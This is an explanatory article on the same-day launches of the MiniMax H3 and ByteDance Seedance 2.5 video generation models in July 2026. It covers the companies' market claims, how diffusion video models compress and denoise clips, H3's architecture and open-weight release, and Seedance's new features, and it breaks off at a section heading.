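# MiniMax H3 and ByteDance Seedance 2.5: the same-day video model launches of 31 July 2026

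## The two launches and how video models work

MiniMax H3 and ByteDance Seedance 2.5 are Chinese AI video models, both released on Friday 31 July 2026. Such models generate video, now usually with sound, from text and other material such as photographs, clips and recordings. H3 makes clips of up to 15 seconds. Seedance 2.5, which some reports called an update to Seedance 2, makes clips of up to 30 seconds. Advertisers use video models heavily, as do makers of micro-dramas (series of very short episodes for phones). Bloomberg treated the two releases as a sign that China leads the United States in this technology.

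### What happened on 31 July

News timestamps suggest that MiniMax announced first. 东方财富网's *MiniMax H3正式发布 计划在未来几天内开放模型权重* (2026), an item on the East Money financial portal, reported the H3 announcement at 09:15 Beijing time. The earliest notice of Seedance 2.5, 华尔街见闻's financial news flash *字节跳动发布视频创作模型Seedance 2.5*, appeared at 12:52, a little over three and a half hours later. Either company may have posted its own announcement somewhat before these news reports.

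MiniMax presented H3 as a general-purpose model that takes text, images, video and audio together and returns video with stereo sound, at resolutions up to 2K, which is higher than 720p or 768p. Customers could use H3 in the company's consumer app, Hailuo AI, or through its API, a paid interface that lets other firms' software use the model, according to DataNorth AI's *MiniMax releases MiniMax H3*. MiniMax also promised open weights, meaning that anyone could download the model's parameters and run them under a licence.

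Seedance 2.5 is a closed model, available only through its maker's apps or paid programming interface (API). ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) lists the video app Jimeng and the chatbot tier Doubao Pro as the first platforms, with API access "coming soon" through the cloud service BytePlus ModelArk. 张 reports in *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次生成翻倍至30秒，AIGC落地加速* that the model was also available on Coze, a ByteDance platform for building AI agents. Outside software companies could therefore start building on H3 while they waited for the Seedance 2.5 API.

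MiniMax is a Hong Kong-listed start-up based in Shanghai. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, counts it among China's "AI tigers", a group of well-funded young companies that build large AI models. Baptista writes that it was founded in 2022 and was the second of the group to list, in January 2026, after Z.AI. *中國AI初創企業MiniMax發布多模態生成模型H3* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong news agency 香港中通社, gives the founding date as June 2021 and describes MiniMax as the first to list. Baptista is probably right about the listing order, since the agency ran a headline about Hong Kong's "first large-model stock" on 8 January, a day before MiniMax's debut. H3 follows two earlier video models, Hailuo 01 and Hailuo 02, and the company also makes language models. Its shares rose by as much as 14% on the day of the launch and closed about 12% up.

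ByteDance owns the short-video platforms TikTok and Douyin, the video editor CapCut, the Doubao chatbot and Jimeng. Through these products it can offer a new video model to a large existing audience, which MiniMax mostly lacks. It had already added the previous version, Seedance 2.0, to CapCut, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

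MiniMax announced H3 on its WeChat account on 31 July, as 香港中通社 reported that evening, and promised in the launch post to release the weights "in the coming days". Some pages wrongly date the launch to 30 July or 3 August. The 30 July date is probably a matter of time zones, because 09:15 on 31 July in Beijing was 21:15 on 30 July in New York. 钛媒体's *天下苦闭源模型久矣，MiniMax要做多模态领域的Deepseek* puts the launch on the morning of Monday 3 August, before the stock market opened, but that was the day MiniMax released the weights.

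Both models were expected. ByteDance said on 23 June that Seedance 2.5 was near the end of internal testing and would come out in early July, according to *字节跳动、MiniMax同日发布新模型 推AI一键完成视频创作* (2026) on 财新网, the Chinese-language site of the business publisher Caixin. In early July, Reuters reported, citing a person with direct knowledge, that MiniMax planned to launch H3 later that month. Seedance 2.5 came out several weeks late, while H3 launched on the last day of its reported schedule.

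There is no good evidence that either company timed its launch against the other. 虎嗅网's *实测MiniMax H3与Seedance 2.5视频模型* (2026), a comparative test on the business site Huxiu, calls 31 July a "collision day" for video models but does not allege that it was planned. 张 reports that several industrial partners, including the carmaker Xpeng, confirmed their use of Seedance 2.5 the same day, so ByteDance is unlikely to have put its announcement together that morning in reply to MiniMax. No public evidence rules out that either company held a finished launch for a suitable date.

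A coincidence is also less remarkable than it looks, because Chinese AI companies release products so often. Liu (2026), in *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements*, reported for the *Global Times* that DeepSeek opened a public test of the interface to its V4-Flash model on the same Friday. Five days later, on 5 August, the retailer JD.com released a video-editing model and ByteDance released a model for live audio and video conversation, as 王 (2026) reported for the *National Business Daily* in *京东开源自研JoyAI-Video-Edit模型，字节、MiniMax争相亮剑，视频模型“暗战”正酣*. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) puts the planned release of the next Seedance generation less than five months after Seedance 2.5.

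### The claim that China leads

Bloomberg's claim circulates in paraphrase. An unsigned, machine-written summary that appears to condense the article, *MiniMax and ByteDance Launch Competing AI Video Models in China* (2026), describes the releases as reflecting a competitive field, "with China emerging as a leader in this field over the US". The summary may not keep the original's emphasis, and it does not mention Kuaishou, the short-video company behind the Kling models.

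The Reuters report does mention Kuaishou. Baptista describes a fast-growing market "led by rivals ByteDance and Kuaishou", with MiniMax as the challenger, and makes no comparison with American video models. Caixin's *ByteDance, MiniMax Roll Out Upgraded AI-Video Models* (2026) describes a race among Chinese developers to fill the gap OpenAI left in the domestic market when it suspended its Sora 2 video model. Of the three reports, only Bloomberg's makes a claim that depends on a comparison with American models.

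The *Financial Times* had made the same comparison as Bloomberg before the July launches, in a story that its Chinese site, FT中文网, carried as *Chinese AI groups pull ahead of US rivals in video generation race*. One of its sources was Ben Chiang, the founder of Director AI, a start-up that makes cartoons and short dramas with generated video. Chiang's company mainly uses Kling and switches to Seedance 2.0 or Hailuo depending on the task and the cost. Chiang said most of the American models the company had tried were not very good at video. This account is useful because the company pays for these models and can choose between suppliers, but it reflects only one customer's experience.

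"China leads" bundles together at least four claims, and some could be true while others are false.

One claim is that the best Chinese models make better video than the best American ones. The most direct evidence comes from blind-vote rankings, in which people choose between two clips without knowing which model made each, and from trials that give several models the same instructions. A company's launch post can't settle the question, since MiniMax cites "early testing" for H3's strengths and ByteDance selected the clips in its announcement.

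Another is that China has more companies near the top. A simple count gives this some support. Besides the developers of the two July models, 王 lists recent activity at Kuaishou, at Alibaba with its Wanxiang models and at Tencent with Hunyuan Video, and JD.com brings the number of companies to six. But having six good developers doesn't mean having the best one. The number of competitors may also shrink. Lu Yanxia, a research director at the market research firm IDC, told 王 that big internet companies such as ByteDance and Kuaishou probably have the advantage in the short and medium term, which would leave a start-up like MiniMax in a harder position.

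Revenue is the third, and the figures are uncertain. ByteDance denied in June that Seedance had reached $2 billion in annualised revenue, according to a related story listed in 每日经济新闻's *字节跳动推出Seedance 2.5模型* (2026). A company can also earn a lot from video because it owns a popular app, regardless of how its model ranks.

The last is wider use. ByteDance says the overseas share of calls to Seedance 2.0 had risen from a third to a half by the end of June, 财新网 reported. That would be a large shift, but the figure is ByteDance's own and doesn't show the model's share of the world market. 财新网 also notes that Seedance 2.0 absorbed the demand that Sora 2 left behind, so any lead in use may come partly from a competitor's exit. Use in a given country also depends on whether the company may legally offer the model there.

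### From a prompt to a five-second clip

Comparisons of quality tend to depend on particular faults, such as garbled lettering, a face that changes halfway through, or a voice out of sync with the lips. Most of these faults come from some stage in how a model makes a clip, and so do the limits on length and size that the companies advertise.

Suppose a user wants a five-second video of a woman who opens an umbrella in the rain and says "Finally". The user types a description and adds a photograph to show the woman's face. The photograph is a reference input, which is an image, clip or recording that specifies a character, motion, style or voice. The video will have 24 frames per second at 1344 by 768 pixels. These are the output figures for H3 in *MiniMax H3*, vLLM's guide to running the model on its serving software.

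That makes 120 frames of about a million pixels each. With three colour values per pixel, the clip contains about 372 million numbers. Stereo sound at 32,000 samples per second, the rate that AImodels.fyi's *Model Highlights* gives for H3, adds 320,000 more. Processing all of these numbers directly would take far too much computation, and most of them are redundant, since one frame of a rainy street looks much like the next.

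**Compression.** Video models therefore work on latents, a compressed numerical form of the video. A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), has an encoder that compresses a clip into latents and a decoder that turns latents back into a clip. Developers train the two together on real footage so that the output resembles the input. They add a penalty that keeps the latents in a smooth, well-filled range, because the decoder will later have to make sensible pictures from latents that didn't come from a real clip.

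A VAE might shrink height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and keep 16 numbers at each remaining position. These are round figures, common among open video models, and serve only to show the arithmetic. The 120 frames would become 30 latent frames of 168 by 96 positions, or about 7.7 million numbers, a 48th of the original. This compression mainly removes fine detail. The lettering on a shop sign a few pixels high may be lost, which is one reason small lettering is hard for these models.

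**Tokens.** The next network is a transformer, the type also used in language models. It processes a sequence of tokens, which in a video model can be small patches of compressed video, slices of sound or pieces of text. If each video token covers two by two latent positions, the umbrella clip comes to 120,960 tokens.

Inside the transformer, a mechanism called attention relates every token to every other, so that the umbrella in the last second can match the umbrella in the first. Full attention needs about 14.6 billion pairings per layer for the five-second clip. The count grows with the square of the length, so a 15-second clip, with three times the tokens, needs nine times the pairings. Going from 15 seconds to 30, as ByteDance did with Seedance 2.5, would quadruple this part of the work unless the design avoids some of it. Stronger compression reduces the count by the same rule. MiniMax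 reports a fourfold gain in effective sequence length from H3's new VAE, and a sequence a quarter as long needs a sixteenth of the pairings.

**Denoising.** Generation starts from latents filled with random numbers, because no video of this woman exists yet for the encoder to compress. A diffusion transformer turns these step by step into latents of a plausible clip.

It acquires this ability in training, from real clips with written descriptions. In one now common version of the method, flow matching, the training program takes the latents x of a real clip and some random noise n and blends them:

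x_t = (1 − t)·x + t·n

At t = 0 the blend is the clean clip, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of t and the description, and has to output n − x, the direction from the clip to the noise. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the squared error of that output over a vast number of clips and blends.

For example, suppose a single latent value is 0.8 when clean and the noise is −1.2. Halfway between them, the blend is −0.2, and the correct direction is −1.2 − 0.8 = −2.0. Going back along that direction for the remaining half recovers the clean value: −0.2 − 0.5 × (−2.0) = 0.8. To generate a new clip, the program starts at t = 1 and repeats this kind of move in small steps, perhaps 50, running the network again for each one.

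Taking one big step would need less computation but give a poor picture. Pure noise is compatible with every clip that fits the description, so the output with the smallest expected error points towards their average. Averaging a thousand clips of a woman with an umbrella gives a blur. After a small step towards the average, the latents fit some arrangements better than others, so the next output is more specific. This repeats at each step. Broad layout and movement tend to settle in the early steps, and texture and edges in the late ones.

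A language model or similar encoder first turns the prompt into vectors that the diffusion transformer can use. According to 王, JD.com's editing model works this way, with a multimodal language model encoding the instructions and a diffusion transformer making the picture. Many systems also strengthen the prompt's effect by running the network twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerating the difference between the two outputs. Too much exaggeration gives harsh colours and stiff movement.

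The VAE's encoder compresses the photograph, and the resulting tokens can join the clip's tokens in the sequence, but without any noise. The noisy tokens that will become the woman's face can then draw on these clean tokens through attention at every step. Each reference adds computation. With the round figures above, a photograph the same size as the video takes up 4,032 tokens, as many as one latent frame. Thirty such photographs, the most that Seedance 2.5 accepts, would add as many tokens as the whole five-second clip.

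The same mechanism handles three tasks that have separate rankings. Text-to-video makes a clip from words alone. Image-to-video starts from a still image. Video editing changes an existing clip, whose latents go into the sequence much as the still image's do. A model can be strong at one task and ordinary at another, because each requires preserving a different amount of what the user supplied.

**Sound.** Older systems often finished a silent clip and left the sound to a second model. H3 and Seedance 2.5 both have native audio, meaning that they generate sound and picture in the same process. In a typical design, a second compressor handles sound, and the sound tokens start as noise and go through the steps together with the video tokens. AImodels.fyi describes H3's core as a "single-stream" transformer, in which all kinds of token pass through the same layers. The word "Finally" and the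 movement of the woman's lips can then influence each other while both are still being generated. Sound adds little computation. At a round figure of 25 tokens per second, the umbrella clip needs only 125 sound tokens, compared with 120,960 for video. The hard part is finding or writing training descriptions that cover the picture, the sound, and how the two relate.

**Decoding.** After the last step, the VAE's decoder turns the 7.7 million latent numbers into 120 frames, and the sound decoder produces the waveform. The video decoder needs a lot of memory, so the vLLM settings for H3 cut the picture into tiles and spread them over several chips. To reach higher resolutions, many systems then use a separate network to enlarge the video, while H3's base model regenerates its own smaller output at 2K.

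The model produces all five seconds from the noise together, so the user can't watch any of the video until the end. 王 puts the usual wait at tens of seconds to several minutes. Fast hardware can make it much shorter. vLLM reports that an accelerated variant of H3 made 15 seconds of video with sound in 10.8 seconds on eight Nvidia B300 chips. The woman's gesture and the street also vary with the starting noise, and if the umbrella opens inside out, the user has to change the prompt or try again. Chinese users call this "drawing cards". Because of these retries, a second of usable video can cost several times the listed price per second.

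## MiniMax H3: how it works and what can be downloaded

H3 makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 24 frames per second, with 32 kHz stereo sound. Aspect ratios range from a very wide 21:9 to an upright 9:16. MiniMax lists 11 languages in which spoken dialogue works reliably, including Chinese, English, Arabic and Japanese. Other languages work to varying degrees.

H3 has two modes. In one, the user writes a prompt and can add a still image for the first frame, the last frame or both, and H3 generates the rest. The other takes up to nine images, three video clips and three sound recordings as references, with a limit of 12 files in all. The clips can total up to 15 seconds, and so can the recordings. A recording can't be the only reference, so a user who wants a particular voice has to supply an image or a clip as well.

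### The three modules

On MiniMax's own service, a request for a 2K clip passes through three modules. The first, H3-Context-IR, rewrites the request as a long structured description ("IR" is short for intermediate representation). It is a chain of models on MiniMax's servers that infer what the user wants and how the reference files relate to each other and to the intended clip. They can also add details the user left out.

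In one editing example published by MiniMax, the source clip shows a young man in a pink suit holding a black lamb in a field, and the user wants him to speak two new lines in a voice from a separate recording. H3-Context-IR's description first defines the man, the clip, its music and the voice recording. It then specifies that the man and the field stay as they are, part of the music continues under the dialogue, and the recording supplies only the tone of voice. Next, it describes the shot, including the exact words and the moment when the man's lips close. The description has separate fields for ambient sound and music.

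MiniMax calls this module critical to output quality, probably because H3 was trained on descriptions of this kind and a one-line prompt is quite unlike them.

The second module, H3-Base, generates the clip and its sound from the description, at 768p. This is the part that people can download.

H3-Regenerate-2K then feeds the 768p clip back into H3 with the original context and generates the video again at 2K. Most systems instead use a separate upscaling network, which usually has only the low-resolution clip as input. If the lettering on a shampoo bottle is a few pixels high at 768p, the clip has too little detail for an upscaler to reproduce it reliably, but H3 can take the lettering from a sharp photograph of the bottle if the context includes one. MiniMax also argues that regeneration makes full use of what the large model has already learned about generating pictures, whereas an upscaler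 would be a smaller, specialised model.

This is a sensible argument, but MiniMax's launch post has no measurements comparing the second pass with a good upscaler. The benefit should also vary with the request. If the user supplied only text, without specifying what is written on the bottle, the second pass has little more information than an upscaler would. Enlarging a video this way also takes a lot of computation.

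### Inside H3-Base

H3-Base encodes text with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters that handles both language and images. H3 uses the internal vectors from the model's 50th layer, not its written answers. These vectors carry much of the meaning of the description. Images and video go through both this encoder and H3's visual VAE, so the transformer gets a reference photograph in two forms, one that mainly captures what the picture shows and one that preserves how it looks.

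Sound goes only through an audio VAE. The language model does not analyze a voice recording, which reaches the transformer as sound, so if the speaker's words matter, the text description has to include them.

The visual VAE shrinks height and width sixteenfold and time fourfold, and keeps 24 numbers at each remaining position, or one for every 128 in the original video. The transformer then groups the positions two by two, so each token covers 32 by 32 pixels over four frames. In the umbrella example, which used round figures, a token covered only 16 by 16 pixels over four frames. After training the VAE's encoder, MiniMax trained an additional decoder, a type of transformer, to reduce the compute needed for decoding and make the picture more faithful. The audio VAE handles the left and right channels separately and turns each into 40 tokens per second.

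The transformer has 33 billion parameters in 52 blocks. Because of the single-stream design, only the input and output layers and some adaptive layer normalisation (AdaLN) branches have separate parameters for video and sound.

Those AdaLN branches hold about 13 billion of the 33 billion parameters. They adjust each layer to the current noise level by scaling and shifting the numbers that pass through it. The adjustments don't depend on the content of the clip, so someone who always uses the same sequence of 50 noise levels can calculate them once, store the results and load only the remaining 20 billion or so parameters into memory. MiniMax published the full set because developers need it to train the model further.

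The published weights also use guidance distillation, a training technique that lets H3 strengthen the prompt's effect with one run of the network per step instead of the usual two. This roughly halves the computation per step, but users lose the usual setting for how strongly the prompt applies.

MiniMax dropped the architecture of Hailuo 02, its previous video model, even though it had considered that design a significant advantage at the time. It judged that the design would add needless complexity to a model meant for many tasks.

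### How MiniMax trained it

Video developers have usually treated text-to-video, image-to-video, motion transfer, voice matching and editing as separate tasks, often with a separate model for each. MiniMax thinks this limited what the models could learn, so it trained H3 on these tasks together from the start. The training included generating images, video with sound, and sound alone from text. It also included what MiniMax calls generalised reference and editing, in which the model receives an image, a recording or a clip and must produce another that relates to it in a stated way. MiniMax did not separate speech from music or sound effects in the audio data.

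With pooling, the model needs a way to tell which task it is doing. A fixed label such as "style transfer" would work for a known list of tasks but not for a request that combines several of them. MiniMax instead described the task in the caption. H3's captions describe the target video, as ordinary training captions do, but also how the context relates to the target and how the items in the context relate to each other.

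MiniMax writes that its reference and editing data came entirely from real, naturally occurring material, which is much easier to collect in large amounts than pairs that someone has to stage or make with an editing program. For example, two shots from the same film might show one actor, first in a kitchen and then on a train. The first shot could serve as context and the second as target, with a caption explaining that the person is the same while the place, the light and the camera movement have changed.

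Writing such captions takes a lot of computation. MiniMax built dedicated models for it, and for most source material they processed around 100,000 tokens to produce a caption of about 4,000. The captions have to cover both sound and picture, which is harder when the video cuts between several shots. When someone uses H3, H3-Context-IR turns their loose request into the kind of text H3 was trained on.

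The variety also made training harder to run efficiently. Including reference files tripled the variance in sequence length, so some chips would have sat idle while others finished. MiniMax separated input understanding from generation and balanced the load across examples, which raised training throughput by nearly 30%.

MiniMax credits the captions for H3's ability to follow instructions. This is plausible, and the regeneration step offers some evidence, since the same base model treats regenerating a clip at a larger size as another reference task. But the launch post doesn't compare H3 with a similar model trained on each task separately, so outsiders can't tell how much of the ability comes from training on the tasks together and how much from better data or a stronger text encoder.

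### Counting the tokens in a clip

The compression figures give a good estimate of how much work a clip takes. A widescreen 768p frame is 1344 by 768 pixels. Dividing each side by 32 gives 42 by 24 positions, or 1,008 tokens, for each latent frame. At 24 frames per second and fourfold compression in time, there are 6 latent frames per second. A 15-second clip therefore has

1,008 × 6 × 15 = 90,720 tokens.

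The five-second umbrella clip took 120,960 tokens with weaker compression, so H3 uses fewer tokens for a clip three times as long. Sound adds only 600 tokens per channel.

vLLM's guide to MiniMax H3 gives 2K video a short side of 1440 pixels, which makes a widescreen frame 2560 by 1440, though the name "2K" is a poor guide to the pixel count. At that size, each latent frame has 80 by 45 positions, or 3,600 tokens, and 15 seconds of video has 324,000 tokens. The regeneration pass also has the 768p clip in its context. If that clip uses its usual 90,720 tokens, the total is 414,720, not counting any other reference files.

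| Clip | Video tokens | Pairings per layer with full attention | Compared with 15 seconds at 768p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds, 768p | 30,240 | 0.9 billion | one ninth |
| 15 seconds, 768p | 90,720 | 8.2 billion | 1 |
| 15 seconds, 2K | 324,000 | 105 billion | 12.8 times |
| 15 seconds, 2K, with the 768p clip as context | 414,720 | 172 billion | 20.9 times |

Going from 768p to 2K multiplies the tokens by about 3.6 and the pairings by 12.8, which is 3.6 squared apart from rounding.

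Actual running time grows more slowly than this, because the rest of the transformer's work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. vLLM measured an 8.7-second clip on four of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips and a 15-second clip on eight. The longer clip had about 1.9 times as many tokens and took roughly 2.7 times as much chip time to denoise. It would have taken 1.9 times as much under proportional growth and 3.5 times as much under square growth. This is only a rough check, because the two set-ups weren't identical.

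Reference clips add computation in the same way. A 15-second output with two reference videos took four B300s 784 seconds, about three and a half times the chip time of the 15-second clip without them. If the reference videos also total 15 seconds, they double the sequence and quadruple the pairings, which is probably a large part of the reason reference video is capped at 15 seconds. Images add much less, since nine of them at 1344 by 768 would take up as many tokens as a second and a half of video.

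One remedy is sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the others. MiniMax introduced it in the final stage of H3's training but left the code out of the first release. The omission matters because sparse attention could greatly reduce the computation needed for a long 2K clip.

### What came out on 3 August

IT之家's *MiniMax H3 通用多模态视频模型将于 8 月 3 日开源，最高可支持 15s 2K 分辨率* (2026) reported that the model-sharing site ModelScope had scheduled the release of the weights for midnight Beijing time on 3 August. Some accounts give the date as 2 August because it was still that day in Europe and America.

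The release covers only H3-Base, with two sets of weights, one for each input mode. Each set includes its own copy of the text encoder and the two VAEs. MiniMax also published guides to writing prompts in the structured format. Developers have to request access on the model's page at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and accept a licence that excludes some territories.

The other two modules remained available only through MiniMax's API. MiniMax said it withheld H3-Context-IR because the module relies on several hosted models and services. Developers can pay to use it or follow the prompt guides to build a substitute. MiniMax said the system's complexity had delayed H3-Regenerate-2K, which it would release when ready. It also promised to release the sparse-attention code in a later update.

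Anyone with the downloaded weights can make 768p clips without contacting MiniMax. To match the 2K service, they have to send the request to H3-Context-IR, run H3-Base on their own machines and then upload the result to MiniMax for regeneration. A studio that wants to keep unreleased footage private is therefore limited to 768p. MiniMax's hosted system also filters prompts and reference files for illegal, pornographic or infringing material, while a fully local run has no such filter unless the operator adds one.

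The delay to the 2K module puzzled some developers, since MiniMax describes it as the base model working on its own output. In the Hugging Face thread *Minimax H3 2K Upscaler?*, AlperKTS asked when it would come out. A reply, apparently from MiniMax, promised to open it once the technology was stable. Another comment asked whether it was "just a module" and not a model, in which case feeding the small clip back into the base model should be enough. MiniMax hasn't explained whether the public weights can already do this properly, or whether the hosted version uses separate weights.

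According to 财经网's *MiniMax H3正式开源，华为昇腾、AMD、HuggingFace、ComfyUI等芯片厂商、开发社区Day 0适配* (2026), nine chip makers had adapted H3 to their products on the day of release. They included AMD, Intel, Huawei's Ascend division and the Chinese companies Moore Threads and Biren. ComfyUI, a popular program for building image and video workflows on a home computer, also supported H3 that day. MiniMax had planned for a range of chips from the earliest stages of H3's design.

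### Running H3 locally

At full precision, with two bytes per parameter, each transformer takes up 66 GB. The text encoder needs another 52 GB and the VAEs about 11 GB. The total is nearly 130 GB for one input mode and 195 GB for both. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top consumer graphics card, has 32 GB of memory.

The simplest solution is to rent or buy data-centre chips. vLLM's recommended set-up of four B300s or similar made an 8.7-second clip at close to full 768p size in 87 seconds, 79 of which were spent on the transformer. Four AMD MI300X chips, an older generation, took 267 seconds for a clip of the same length. Huawei's Ascend 950PR can also run the model, but a single chip has to store the transformer at lower precision and can serve only one of the two modes.

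Home users have to shrink the model or use offloading, which keeps most of it in the computer's main memory and moves parts to the graphics card as needed. Atlas Cloud, a company that sells access to AI models, puts the smallest working download at 42.5 GB, down from 123.6 GB at full precision. Each transformer shrinks to 21 GB, about what 20 billion parameters occupy at one byte each. Atlas Cloud also cites ComfyUI's statement that a 12 GB card can run H3 with offloading.

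Even when the model can run with offloading, a clip may take a very long time, because data moves back and forth at every denoising step. vLLM also describes a way to run the full-size model on two RTX 5090s at 1344 by 768, but it needs about 384 GB of main memory, far more than an ordinary PC has. Two RTX 4090s, with 24 GB each, have to start at 1024 by 576.

Local users also have fewer input options. In late November, vLLM's software accepted either one reference image with one recording, or one or more video clips without a separate recording. Combining nine images with several clips still requires MiniMax's service or different software.

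Other developers have cut H3's running time substantially. FastVideo, a project for speeding up video models, trained versions that need only four or eight denoising steps. On eight B300s, the original took about 113 seconds to make a 15-second clip in 50 steps. A four-step version took 14.2 seconds, or 10.8 with FastVideo's own form of sparse attention. Almost all of the gain came from using fewer steps. Sparse attention cut the remaining time by about a quarter and should help more with longer sequences.

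These versions don't reproduce the original output exactly, and faster generation can reduce quality. In a separate test, vLLM reused some results from one denoising step to the next. This cut denoising time by 30%, but similarity to the original output fell to 0.83, where 1 means identical. The lower score doesn't necessarily mean the clip was worse, but it suggests that H3 is sensitive to shortcuts in denoising.

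### What developers made of it

Many developers liked the results. One Hugging Face post is titled *This is currently the best open‑source video model*, and another user, a 3D animator, praised the picture quality and how closely H3 followed prompts. The animator starts with a still from a scene, has H3 generate the movement, and then animates the real characters by hand with the clip as a guide, so clients who refuse AI-generated footage never receive any. These comments come from people who chose to download the model, so they are weak evidence of how H3 compares with closed competitors.

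The post that called H3 the best also complained that VAE encoding and decoding ran very slowly, even on powerful cards. Its author suspected that a fixed limit on chunk size was to blame. However, vLLM cut decoding from 8.2 seconds to 2.4, a small part of the total, by splitting the work across four B300s. That isn't possible with a single card, and decoding takes up a bigger share of the time in the four-step versions because denoising is much shorter. FastVideo has since published a lighter decoder.

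A much harsher post, *Where is the money, Lebowski?*, called H3 a "duct-tape" assembly of separate models, padded to about 500 GB. Its author objected to the borrowed encoder, the two nearly identical transformers and the heavily compressed sound.

MiniMax presented H3 as a model that breaks down the boundaries between tasks, yet it released separate transformer weights for prompts with opening or closing frames and for prompts with reference files. MiniMax evidently combined the tasks in the main training and specialised the two versions afterwards. That is a reasonable way to get good results on each task, but it makes the downloadable H3 less unified than the launch post suggests.

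The Hugging Face repository is inconveniently large, as critics complain, but its size has little to do with the model's design. The repository holds the model in two file formats, and in one of them each transformer comes with its own copy of the encoder and VAEs, so nobody needs to download all of it.

Using another company's encoder is common practice, and MiniMax discloses it, though Alibaba deserves part of the credit for how well H3 follows prompts. Compression has no bearing on whether audio is native, so the post is wrong to treat the 800-fold reduction in the audio rate, from 32,000 samples to 40 tokens per second, as proof that H3's "native" audio is fake. Each token holds a set of numbers from which a trained decoder rebuilds the waveform, and H3 handles the picture in much the same way.

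Researchers have also started to use the weights. *H3-World* (2026) builds on H3 to try to control a generated world through language. *Can MiniMax-H3 Reason About the Physical World?* (2026) tests whether the model's clips respect constraints in the inputs, such as whether a continued video fits the accompanying sound. Human reviewers failed clips that broke a constraint, even if they looked convincing. Access to the weights helps a great deal with work that modifies the model, though a test like this can be done without it.

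### Where the release stood in December

MiniMax announced at a partner day in Shanghai on 6 December that H3 had been downloaded 205 million times in four months. 鞭牛士Bianews' *MiniMax闫俊杰：H3累计下载量破2亿次，近30天约26次/秒* (2026) reported that other developers had made 1,893 derivative repositories and that more than 100 universities and laboratories were using the model. Downloads had averaged about 26 per second over the previous 30 days. That is about 67 million, a third of the four-month total, so interest was still growing.

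The download figure is a poor measure of use, and it certainly doesn't mean 205 million users. If every download included even the smallest transformer, which is 21 GB, 26 downloads per second would mean more than 500 GB of traffic each second for a month. The count probably includes many requests for small files and repeated fetches by automated systems. The number of derivative repositories is better evidence of use, since someone had to create each one.

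Most of what MiniMax had promised for later was apparently still missing. Its launch post said the full technical report would come "soon", but there was no sign of it by early December. H3-World had good reason to cite such a report but instead cites the model's GitHub page, as accessed on 28 August. vLLM's guide in late November included neither the 2K module nor MiniMax's own sparse attention, and the only trained sparse attention it offered for H3 was FastVideo's. MiniMax could have released something with little notice, but vLLM updates its guide often and would have had an obvious use for the 2K module and the sparse attention.

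No successor to H3 had appeared either. MiniMax launched M4, a language model with a million-token context, at about the time of the partner day, according to headlines on ITBear's *MiniMax H3下载破2亿，闫俊杰谈下一代视频模型* (2026). The launch matters for video because in July MiniMax had listed abilities taken from its M-series language models as a priority for the next H-series model, along with a larger size and finer visual detail.

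第一财经's *MiniMax创始人闫俊杰：下一代视频模型，是智能的视觉表达层* (2026) reports that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, spoke about the next generation of video models at the event without giving a name or a date. Yan described the diffusion transformer as a kind of visualisation tool that a language model can work with, and expects generation to become interactive and real-time. H3 is some way from that, since even its fastest versions deliver a clip only once it is finished.

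## ByteDance Seedance 2.5: longer clips, more references, finer editing

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0, the predecessor of Seedance 2.5, in China in February 2026. The older model makes clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p, with stereo sound. Users can add up to nine images, three video clips and three sound recordings as references. The combined limit is 12 files, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance unveils Seedance 2.5, a 30-second native 4K AI video model*. MiniMax later set the same limits for H3.

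### What Seedance 2.0 left to improve

ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0 Official Launch* (2026) describes a "unified" architecture that generates picture and sound jointly from text, images, video and audio. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025) gives more detail about the previous version, a diffusion transformer with two branches and a module that connects them so that speech and lip movements can line up. After the main training, ByteDance fine-tuned the model on selected high-quality clips. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, with reward models that imitate people's judgments scoring the output for motion, appearance and sound. ByteDance also made generation more than ten times faster, mainly by training the model to need fewer denoising steps.

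Seedance 2.0 also has a technical report, Team Seedance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026), but it is almost entirely about evaluation and omits the parameter count, training data and network design. *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* noted that ByteDance's launch announcement called the architecture "sparse", which could mean sparse attention or a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token. Only sparse attention would change how quickly the amount of computation rises with clip length.

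ByteDance had experts rate clips on its own test set, SeedVideoBench 2.0. Seedance 2.0 came first in most categories, which is not surprising for a test designed by the model's developer. Its weakest reference task was seamlessly extending an existing video. Only 32% of its extensions got full marks for following the request, against 89% for Google's Veo 3.1, although Veo could extend only videos it had generated itself. When Seedance 2.0 continued a story, colours could shift, and characters sometimes went missing or appeared twice.

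It also had trouble combining references. On a three-point scale for following the task, it scored 2.80 when reproducing a subject from an image, but 2.29 when the request paired an image with a voice recording.

### What changed in Seedance 2.5

Seedance 2.5 generates up to 30 seconds of video in one pass. Google's Gemini Omni Flash stops at about 10 seconds, according to *ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 generates 30-second video clips with built-in audio* (Kobsik, 2026). Users can then extend the Seedance clip several times, which ByteDance says makes videos of several minutes possible. One of ByteDance's examples follows a singer in a single take from the dressing room, along a backstage corridor and out in front of an arena crowd.

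The model accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 sound recordings as references at once. The video clips can total no more than 30 seconds, so ten clips can average at most three seconds each. The recordings have a separate 30-second limit. A recording can be the only reference, which H3 doesn't allow. The model can generate speech in 11 languages, according to AdGreetz, an advertising software company that offers it.

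Seedance 2.5 accepts a new kind of reference, the clay render, which is a 3D animation without colours, materials or realistic light, such as a film crew might make to plan a shot. The render specifies where objects stand, how they move and where the camera goes, and the model fills in the surfaces and lighting. This is useful because spatial instructions are hard to put into words. For example, "The camera passes between the second and third towers and turns left" doesn't specify the distances, the speed or the angle.

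Timestamps let the user assign instructions to particular seconds. They work in the original prompt and in later edits, where the user can change a character, an action or a sound in one part of a clip and keep the rest. ByteDance also improved green-screen editing, in which the model replaces the background and adjusts the subject's clothes, hair and lighting to match.

### How one prompt divides the work

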